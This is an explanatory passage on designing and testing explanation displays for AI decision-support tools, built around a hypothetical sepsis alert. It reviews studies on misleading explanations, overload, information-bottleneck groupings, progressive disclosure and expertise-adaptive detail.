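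The clearest lasting effect was on the written descriptions, where the group given wrong explanations scored lower than the group given only answers (p = 0.046). People may therefore keep classifying buildings fairly well while giving the wrong reasons.

People who know the subject seem somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues studied 136 people who identified birds with the help of an AI. According to Baer and colleagues, wrong explanations made participants less accurate, and non-experts' accuracy fell most. An explanation that seems harmless when senior physicians test it could still mislead a trainee.

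Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged an AI's suggestions for 80 chest X-rays. The suggestions were right 70% of the time and came with either no explanation, a heatmap of the important areas, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

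When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The text misled people most when it was fairly accurate but the AI's suggestion was wrong. They were then about ten points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Apparently, a true description of something in the image can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

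Text also made people more likely to accept correct suggestions that came with poor explanations, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants nevertheless ranked text first and heatmaps last. They estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues used the same image classifier for both. Asking operators which explanation they prefer would not have revealed the risk.

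### Checks before operators use the display

The designer should first measure how often the display agrees with the model. For a surrogate, this can be the share of inputs for which both give the same output. The designer should measure it separately on three sets of inputs, because a single average can hide poor agreement on rare cases.

| Inputs | Example for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | A random sample of recent patients |
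| Rare | Transplant patients, pregnant women and others that physicians consider unusual |
| Shifted | Patients from another hospital, or from after a change of laboratory equipment |

It also helps to count separately the cases where the surrogate shows a low risk but the model gives a high one, since these could lead the nurse to miss a sick patient.

A chart of how much each input contributed makes no predictions to compare with the model's, so the designer can test it by changing the inputs in order of their supposed importance and seeing whether the first ones affect the model's output most. Baer and colleagues warn that the result can depend on how the inputs are changed, and that different measures of soundness can disagree. For a missing heart rate, the designer could try both an average value and another patient's value. If the ranking looks sound with only one of them, the test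 has not established whether it is sound.

The designer should test a feature's label on examples that fit it and examples that don't. For the label "plants", these could be passages about gardens, factories and trees, including some that never use the word "plant". For an ordinary input, the designer should look for other inputs that carry the same information, such as the second education column in the income data.

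The display should also state what it leaves out, but this helps only if people notice the statement when they need it. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. One asked whether it had the lyrics, then reread the list and concluded that it probably didn't. A short note beside the ranking, such as "This does not show whether a finding raised or lowered this patient's score", would be hard to miss.

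Finally, the designer should test what operators wrongly infer from each display. The designer can write some statements that operators can judge from the display and some that they can't, then ask operators to mark each one "true", "false" or "cannot tell from this display". Early interviews are a good source of tempting false conclusions to include. If many operators confidently choose "true" or "false" when the display doesn't give enough information to tell, it needs changing.

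A designer could check whether operators are reading the content at all by showing them a few charts with scrambled labels, like those in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. The designer should use these charts only in a test, and tell people afterwards which ones were false.

### Adding a second explanation

A list of everything a display omits would be too long to read. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misunderstanding of the first. They suggest choosing one that adds something new, offers a broader or more detailed view, avoids repetition, and shares enough context with the first for people to connect the two.

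In one example, a model predicts a person's risk of a heart attack. A chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the person may conclude that they only need to lower their cholesterol. A second explanation shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would be enough to change the prediction. On its own, this could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributed more.

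The same approach could work for the sepsis tool:

| First explanation | Likely misunderstanding | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input across all patients | The top input also mattered most for this patient | Each input's contribution to this patient's score |
| Each input's contribution to this patient's score | The reading with the largest contribution must be unusual | How common that reading is among all patients |
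| Smallest change that would lower the alert | The inputs to change are the most important ones | Each input's contribution to this patient's score |

Xuan and colleagues also describe how much a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. If Y contains ten facts and three of them are already in X, the gain is seven. The gain is largest when the explanations share nothing, but people may then struggle to connect them, so some overlap is desirable. The framework includes possible measures of information, such as length or the number of new concepts, but does not specify which to use, so two designers who chose different measures could disagree about which pair is best.

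Showing two explanations together may also fail to correct a misunderstanding. Neither heart-attack explanation shows that more exercise would protect this person's heart, but people may still infer that it would, so a designer has to test what they conclude from seeing both.

Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their pairs on people but plan to compare them with simple statements of an explanation's limits. The closest evidence is the X-ray study, which combined text with heatmaps but did not choose them by these criteria. The combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when good explanations came with correct suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. When good explanations came with wrong suggestions, or poor ones with correct suggestions, it did not help and may have made people less accurate. People took about 43 seconds per X-ray with the combination, compared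 with 36 without an explanation.

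## Checking where a detailed display overwhelms

A display can be accurate and complete and still fail because the operator doesn't find the part that matters. Suppose the sepsis tool shows thirty bars for the readings behind a score and, in small type, the time of the latest blood pressure reading. If that reading is four hours old, its time is the most important thing on the screen, but a nurse with one minute may spend it looking at the bars instead.

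Each item added to a display takes some of the operator's attention, and people can keep only a few items in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has room for about seven items. But a familiar group counts as one item. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A chart of thirty bars can therefore overload a nurse who sees each bar separately, but not a data scientist who recognises a pattern in them.

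Fuller explanations can also help, as they did in the music-recommender study, so a designer can't judge a display by its length. Operators' behavior can show signs of overload, but each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | Example | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slower answers | The physician takes fifteen minutes instead of ten | Careful reading |
| Lower accuracy | The nurse makes more wrong calls with the longer display | A false or badly worded display |
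| Missed anomalies | The physician overlooks a temperature typed in the wrong unit | Too much trust in the score |
| Reported effort | The nurse rates the display as very demanding | A difficult patient |
| Giving up on the display | The physician stops opening the charts | A score that matches the physician's own judgement |

Reported effort is the easiest sign of overload to collect and perhaps the hardest to interpret. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) points out that a slow interface may raise frustration while a complicated task raises mental demand. Designers should therefore look at the separate Task Load Index scales as well as the total. Effort can also accompany success. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people who remembered more of the task information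 reported slightly more mental demand (a correlation of 0.13). *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a survey, asked people more specifically how hard it was to tell important from unimportant information in an explanation.

### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, in which they changed how they presented a model but kept its predictions the same. In the first, the model predicted apartment prices from either two facts or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts, and both versions of the model gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment.

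The two-input formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. Following it more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

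The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The tool displayed a price of $1.5 million for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000, because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Hardly anyone would pay $700,000 for two spare bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the formula had enough information to work out that the price was too high, but their estimates stayed closer to it than those of people who could not see the formula (p = 0.003).

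The published statistics imply an average gap of about $37,000 between these groups, which is small compared with a price of $1.5 million. For the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula were no closer to the model's price, but they were further from the real price of $649,000. People without any model did better on this apartment than people with one.

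The other three experiments tested possible reasons for the result:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse when people saw the formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the rest of the country | Worse when people saw the formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
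| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

The warning in the fourth experiment said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked people to take this into account. It improved estimates for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the warning, people who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't.

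### Overload, anchoring or trust

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This fits the fourth experiment, where pointing out the combination almost removed the difference, and the third, where people had to look at each apartment before they saw the formula.

Neither result establishes whether the detailed display overwhelmed people. The warning told people what to look for, so it could also have helped someone who trusted the model too much. The third experiment had a shorter practice phase than the first two and did not ask people to guess the model's predictions. Either change might have affected the result.

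The two-input formula also contains only three numbers, which fit easily in working memory. The number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people corrected the error, though eight inputs should have made them much worse if the amount of information were the whole problem. Distraction is a more plausible explanation than overloaded working memory. People may have been too busy with the sum to think about the apartment.

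There is better evidence that the eight-input formula was too much for people judging ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates had the largest errors. But the researchers had not planned to test for this pattern.

Anchoring is another possible cause. People who have just seen a number tend to give an estimate close to it. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the real price. Those who knew the two-input formula could guess that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those who didn't often assumed that it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and saw a lower number while estimating. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still did worse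 without a warning, so that kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

People might also trust a model more because they can see how it works. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw only the eight-input model's predictions, but the second experiment did not find this difference. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

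weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

If someone first says $1 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.4. This weight did not differ significantly between those two groups. But in an analysis of all four ways of showing the model, visibility did affect it (p = 0.001), apparently by moving people towards the model. Trust may therefore still play some part.

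Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied trust more directly in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their study, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI that the researchers had manipulated to make some clear errors. About half also saw a chart of the inputs behind each of the AI's answers. The researchers kept the chart short to avoid overload.

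The charts made the AI seem more transparent, which was linked to people's errors in two opposite ways. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly linked to giving up fewer correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. But people who saw it as more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those beliefs were linked to giving up more correct answers. The researchers assigned only the charts at random and measured the beliefs with a questionnaire afterwards, so the beliefs may not have caused the errors. The result is still a reason not to blame overload for every missed error, since even a short explanation may lead people to rely on a model too much.

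No independent team appears to have repeated the apartment experiments. They are good evidence that showing people a model's workings can make them worse at catching an error, but weaker evidence that overload is the reason.

### Which kinds of detail cost the most time

Lage and colleagues tested several kinds of detail separately. They wrote lists of rules, supposedly from an AI, describing which foods or medicines suited an alien. They chose an alien so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict the AI's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions.

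| Kind of detail | What the researchers varied | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule length | 2 to 10 rules, with 2 or 5 items in each conclusion | Around 10 seconds |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 concepts that combined several facts | Around 20 seconds |
| Repeated terms | Each fact appeared in 2 to 5 places | A few seconds at most, and possibly none |

Each new concept added about six seconds, compared with about one second for each extra rule. People also rated lists with more rules or concepts as harder to use.

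Lage and colleagues also varied whether a concept had a name, defined on a separate line, or was written out in full wherever it applied. They expected names to save time, but people took 8 seconds longer with them in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medicine version. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study that used only the checking task, found a similar pattern. One of its invented concepts was "windy", which meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing.

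A designer might therefore avoid inventing a term such as "circulation alert" for low blood pressure or a fast heart rate, because nurses would have to learn it from the display. This concern does not apply to terms they already use.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but this does not show that detail is harmless. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, set no strict time limit, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. People could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer, which a nurse with one minute cannot do.

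The type of question had a larger effect than most of the detail in the display. People took roughly 10 to 20 seconds longer to say whether changing a fact would matter than to predict a recommendation, and made more mistakes, so a display that is manageable for one question may be too much for another.

A newer experiment, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), compared ways of leaving irrelevant detail out of rule-like explanations. The choice did affect how many answers people got right, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). People still rated all the explanations as equally useful.

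### Mixed results on longer explanations

Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, asked 573 people to judge AI systems for deciding which patients to treat first and for forecasting whether offenders would reoffend. People saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations had a stronger effect on both than detailed ones, which surprised the researchers because the simple ones contained less information.

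Ferguson and colleagues report these effects for both settings combined. The only difference they report between the settings is that people thought the crime-forecasting system was less fair. The amount of detail did not change how fair people found the systems or how they felt about using AI. The researchers suggest that information overload may explain their results, but they measured people's judgements of the explanations and did not test whether anyone had missed something important.

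In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) showed 32 people short or detailed descriptions of the data used to train an AI. The detailed descriptions took more effort, but people preferred them and felt they understood the system better. According to the study's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who saw all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques of the system than people who saw a summary, so a preference for detail is weak evidence that people can use it.

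Explanations can even reduce effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with an algorithm that suggests which settings to try next. They reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without, and the format made no detectable difference to overall workload. A good explanation can save people from working out the reason for a suggestion themselves.

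Medical specialists did not report more mental demand from added detail either. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI. The AI first gave only a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage. Stress rose significantly only when the location first appeared (p = 0.015), so this may be a chance result.

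Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but in their own figures demand was slightly lower with that display than with the diagnosis alone. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have hidden an increase. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), reported that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

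Explanations help so little on average that even a modest loss of attention could cancel the benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments in which 7,706 people made decisions using AI advice, with or without explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. In the most reliable studies the gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance. The analysis did not cover time or effort.

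### When people stop reading

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that many people barely looked at the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. In some sessions, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

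Spillner and colleagues found little sign that people were careless, although this looks like giving up. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on difficult cases. People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. The AI always agreed in the case with the hidden instruction, so they had little reason to read on.

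Reading an explanation can also take more effort than it saves. Stanford HAI's article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, about research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, notes that explanations of hard tasks were often as complex as the tasks. A physician may reasonably skip a chart if examining the patient takes no longer than reading it.

Skipping becomes dangerous when people accept an explanation without checking it. Spillner and colleagues presented the same information as highlights, a bar chart or text. People took about four times as long with text as with no explanation, and text was the most persuasive format. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 76.7% of the time and from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 73.3% of the time, so the text didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

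### Checks for overload

The designer can compare a short and a detailed version of the display using the same cases and the same model. Different operators should see each version, because someone who has used the detailed one will remember what it contained. A third group should work without the display, to show whether either version helps.

**Time limits.** The designer should test operators both without a time limit and with the time they have at work, which is one minute for the nurse. If the detailed version does worse only under the limit, it may still suit the physician. The designer should time wrong answers as well as right ones, since overloaded people may give up and answer quickly.

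Designers can test whether a detailed display overwhelms operators by giving them a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If operators miss more tones with the detailed display than with a simpler one, it is probably taking more of their attention, even if their answers are just as good. On a hospital ward, the tone could be a monitor alarm. The designer should tell operators which task has priority and report the results for both, because some people will neglect one to do well on the other.

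To test whether operators notice anomalies among ordinary cases, the designer could take thirty old patient records and put a problem in three of them, such as an outdated blood pressure reading or a temperature in the wrong unit. The problems should appear at unpredictable points and affect the score enough to matter. The designer should also count how often operators report a problem in an ordinary record, because otherwise someone who reports a problem in every record would get a perfect result.

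The problems need to vary so that participants can't rely on memorising the answers. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants had to recognise bad suggestions by noticing that the explanation cited an irrelevant factor, such as rush-hour traffic. A few said they found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule. The researchers then increased the number of possible written explanations from 6 to 47.

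After the last case, the designer can ask the operator what they had noticed in each case where they missed a problem. An operator who never saw that the blood pressure reading was four hours old probably needs a less crowded display or a warning, but removing detail is unlikely to help one who saw it and followed the score anyway.

The designer can then test the two changes that seemed to help with the apartments. A warning about unusual readings is useful only if the tool can detect them, so the test should include problems the tool would miss. Asking for the operator's own judgement first takes time and can make them reluctant to change their mind. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had spent longer on their first decision were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed. The test should therefore include cases where the operator is likely to be wrong and the model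 right.

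## Setting the amount of detail for each operator

A designer can simplify a crowded display by deleting items or by merging cases that the operator can treat alike into one entry. For example, a sepsis display that shows "high risk" instead of 83% merges all the patients above some threshold. Choosing which cases to merge is the hard part, and information theory offers a way to do it.

### The information bottleneck

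The information bottleneck is a method for sorting inputs into groups that are simple but still informative. It looks for the grouping with the highest value of

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the full input, such as all of a patient's readings. Y is what the operator wants to know, such as the model's risk score. Z is the group that the display puts the input in. I(Y;Z) is the amount of information the group gives about Y. I(X;Z) is the amount of information the group keeps about X, which measures complexity. The designer chooses β (beta), which sets how heavily complexity counts against a grouping. A higher β favours fewer, broader groups.

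Both amounts are in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If every input belongs to exactly one group, the complexity is

I(X;Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of inputs in a group and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Two equal groups cost 1 bit, and four cost 2 bits.

Suppose a model has eight equally likely inputs, with outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the display groups the inputs and shows each group's average output. The error in the table is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the number shown and the model's actual output.

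| Grouping | Numbers shown | Complexity | Information about the output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, one for each value | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Low (1, 1, 2, 2) and high (7, 7, 8, 8) | 1.5, 7.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Odd (1, 1, 7, 7) and even (2, 2, 8, 8) | 4, 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 9 |
| Two groups that each contain 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 4.5, 4.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 9.25 |
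| One group | 4.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9.25 |

With the low and high groups, every number shown is off by 0.5, so the error is 0.25. The two mixed groups also require showing two numbers, but both numbers are the same, so they are no more accurate than a single group. Accuracy therefore depends on the choice of grouping as well as the number of groups.

The formula counts bits and ignores how far apart the values are, which is a serious fault in a display of risk. The odd and even groups give as much information about the output as the low and high groups, because either grouping narrows four possible values down to two. But with the odd and even groups, a reader who sees "4" cannot tell whether the output is 1 or 7.

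In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) therefore measure squared error instead of I(Y;Z). They suggest finding the highest complexity that keeps workload acceptable, then choosing the grouping with the smallest error at that level. With a limit of 1 bit, this gives the low and high groups.

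### Rare cases

The average error can be small even when the error on a rare case is large. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally likely inputs have an output of 1, and the last, which might be the one patient who needs urgent treatment, has an output of 11. If the display puts all the inputs in one group, it shows their average output, 1.1. The mean squared error is only 0.99, but the display is wrong by 9.9 on the rare input.

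Giving the rare input its own group removes the error and uses only about 0.08 bits, because that group rarely comes up. But it also adds only about 0.08 bits of information about the output, so the original formula gives it little weight. A designer who relied on the formula could use the whole allowance on finer distinctions between common cases. It is safer to limit both the largest error in any dangerous case and the average error.

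The low price is also slightly misleading. However rarely the extra group appears, the operator still has to learn what it means.

The best grouping depends on what the designer chooses as Y. For the nurse, Y might be whether the score is high enough to call the physician. Two patients with the same high score then belong in the same group, even if one has a fever and the other has low blood pressure. The physician needs them in separate groups, because they may need different treatment. A single set of groups would not suit both operators, whatever the value of β.

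### Tests of the idea with people

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether error and complexity predict how well people understand a display and how much effort understanding it takes. Their displays explained reward functions, the formulas that score how good each situation is for an AI agent. The reward depended on the agent's position in a grid of 25 squares in one experiment, and on how much blue a colour contained in the other.

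Participants saw heat maps that merged the squares or colours into between one and eight regions. They then ranked squares or colours by value, chose a route to collect the most reward, and filled in the Task Load Index. Some maps used groupings that ignored the reward, such as vertical strips of the grid, so the researchers could compare maps that were equally complex but had different errors, as with the low and high groups and the mixed groups in the example.

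Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment, and the researchers left six of them out of the analysis. Forty-seven completed the colour experiment, and the researchers left out two. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. Those listed without a p-value were significant at p < 0.001.

| Task | Error and ranking score | Error and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
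| Grid with random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with rewards that fall with distance from the best square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours with smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours with uneven rewards | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The strong link between error and the ranking score is unsurprising, since nobody can rank squares correctly from a map that merges the good ones with the bad. The link between complexity and workload is more useful to a designer but much weaker. All four correlations are positive, but only one is significant on its own. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two tasks in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, the link was significant in both experiments. More complex maps probably take more effort, but the number of bits predicts that effort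 only roughly.

Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result on colour routes. Some people guessed the best route even with an uninformative map. The colour map was also separate from the grid where people chose their route, so they had to translate between the two. In the sepsis tool, the designer could avoid this step by marking the groups on the patient's chart.

The experiments did not vary expertise, so they cannot show whether a physician could handle 3 bits where a nurse could handle only 1, or whether a data scientist would find the same map less demanding. The method can rank groupings for an operator once the designer has set a limit, but the designer has to test that operator to find the limit.

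### Practical ways to control detail

A designer can also control when detail appears and who sees it. The table lists six methods, which a tool can combine.

| Method | Example in the sepsis tool | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive disclosure | The score appears first, and the findings behind it after a click | The nurse never clicks |
| Named groupings | One bar stands for all the readings about breathing | The name suggests more or less than the bar covers |
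| Flagged exceptions | A warning says that the blood pressure reading is four hours old | The tool has no warning for an unforeseen problem |
| Separate views by role | The nurse and the physician get different opening screens | A role's view lacks something that one person in it needs |
| User-set detail | A switch offers a short and a full version | People choose the version that feels comfortable |
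| Adaptive detail | The tool estimates what the operator knows and adjusts | A wrong estimate hides something important |

### Progressive disclosure

Designers used progressive disclosure long before modern AI. Early word processors hid their advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) proposed using the same approach for explanations of AI, after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

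One version of the program showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, the 74 people in the analysis expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 people preferred each version. Thirteen people who preferred the plain gauge called the colours distracting, but average scores on the Task Load Index were almost identical for the two versions.

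Hiding the detail also gave some people a false idea of the program. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge said it took the whole context into account, but both versions used the same model, which only added up the effects of single words. The colours also exposed mistakes that the gauge hid. For example, one person saw that the program had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in their text, as unimportant.

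Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students. Half of them could see the word colours only after finishing their text and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Several students wanted to see only the few most important words. One strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, but some students assumed that the rating was the balance of green words to red ones, so they thought the gauge contradicted the colours. After seeing the colours, one student asked whether they could click the button again, hoping it would explain why the program worked that way.

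The researchers therefore suggested a sequence in which each press reveals a little more. For a medical risk model, it would go as follows:

1. The risk score, with a short explanation in words.
2. Charts of the findings that contributed most.
3. Similar patients and what happened to them.
4. A tool for changing the patient's details and watching the score respond.

They did not test this sequence. They also suggest that people may benefit from a simple first display that hides possible errors while they form a rough idea of the system. This is bad advice for a tool whose operators are supposed to catch errors, although it might make a program more pleasant to use. The first display should show the nurse that a reading is out of date, without requiring a button press.

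Anik and Bunt tested progressive disclosure directly in their study of training-data descriptions. Revealing the description on request did not effectively reduce the workload of the 32 participants, though it made them feel they had learned more. The workload may have been too low to reduce much, since *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) reports that it averaged only 3.5 out of 7 even with the detailed descriptions. People also read some parts of these descriptions and overlooked others, so they could feel well informed despite missing important information.

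The study's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes the results more favorably, reporting that staged detail was about as easy to process as a summary. The published paper's abstract contradicts this and is safer to rely on.

Showing detail only on request can also weaken its effect. *Why should I trust you?* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with consumers who were not AI experts. People felt they understood more when explanations were more detailed, but this effect was weaker when the explanation appeared only on request. Both results were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The experiments measured how well people thought they understood, so they do not show which format taught them more.

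The evidence for progressive disclosure is therefore thin. The technique may still be a sensible way to fit a full explanation onto a small screen, provided the first screen is enough for someone who never goes further. The order of explanations may also matter. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research suggesting that people understand a system more accurately if they see a general explanation before the details of single cases.

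### Names, warnings and separate views

The information bottleneck can find useful groups, but it doesn't name them. Invented names slowed people down in experiments by Lage and colleagues, so the designer can start with groups already used in hospital notes and check how much error each one adds. If the mathematically best group has no natural name, a slightly less accurate one that every nurse recognises may work better.

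Flagging exceptions addresses the weakness in the example of the 100 inputs. The display can stay simple for the 99 ordinary cases and show a warning for the other one, like the warning that helped people with the unusual apartments. The warning should name the problem, because a nurse who sees only "unusual patient" has to search for it. The designer also has to choose the threshold carefully, because a warning that appears for half of all patients no longer marks an exception.

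Separate views by role are easy to build, since the tool already identifies users when they log in, but the nurse's view could become a shortened copy of the data scientist's. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how people without AI expertise discuss AI systems, points out that common methods such as SHAP and surrogate models suit experts. Other people also need justifications of the choices behind a system. A nurse might want to know why the hospital set the alert threshold at 60% and who can change it, which charts of the model's inputs would not show.

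People in the same role differ in what they know, so each role's view should be only a starting point. A nurse, for example, should be able to open the data scientist's charts.

### Detail that the operator or the tool adjusts

The simplest way to allow for such differences is to let people set the level of detail themselves. One of Springer and Whittaker's participants said they would not have minded the coloured words if they could have turned them off. But people are not always good judges of what they need. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did, yet were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. A newcomer could easily choose the short version and never look at the rest.

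A tool can instead estimate what the person knows. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that does this for each question someone types to a chatbot. A language model is given the question and measurements such as typing speed, pauses between keys and the number of corrections. It is also given ten of the person's earlier questions, each with the level of expertise the person reported. It then rates the person on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and the chatbot adjusts its vocabulary and detail to match.

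Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business asked 1,270 questions across all three subjects. ExPerT's estimates differed from the students' own ratings by 0.40 points on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. The error was already 0.49 when the model used only the text of the questions, so most of the improvement did not depend on the typing measurements.

The typing did help with some ambiguous questions. A self-described expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's request, but the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, which suggested expertise. Typing alone could also mislead, as when it made a self-described beginner in chemistry look proficient.

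Students rated answers written for their self-reported level 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. In a follow-up with 16 of them, answers based on ExPerT's estimates scored 3.98, about the same as answers based on self-reports (4.01) and better than ordinary answers (3.59). Within a session, some students raised their ratings of their own expertise as a topic became familiar, and others lowered them when they met an idea they did not know. A profile that a tool fills in only at the first login would miss these changes.

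This is good evidence that people like answers pitched at their own level. It doesn't show that people learn more from such answers, because the main outcome was satisfaction and the students' own ratings defined the correct level. The answers were also about school subjects, so the study provides little evidence about readouts of a model.

Typing is also a questionable signal in a hospital. Park and colleagues warn that typing speed can reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, and that recording keystrokes raises privacy concerns. The system's estimates were less accurate when it had to rely on examples from other people.

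Adaptive displays can also cause confusion when a nurse and a physician on a ward discuss a patient by phone. If the tool has adjusted their screens differently, one may refer to a chart that the other cannot see. A tool could avoid most of this confusion by adapting only definitions and wording, and showing everyone the same score and warnings.

### The expertise reversal effect

All these methods require some idea of how detail should change with expertise. Research on teaching offers one, the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners can become useless to more advanced learners or even hold them back.

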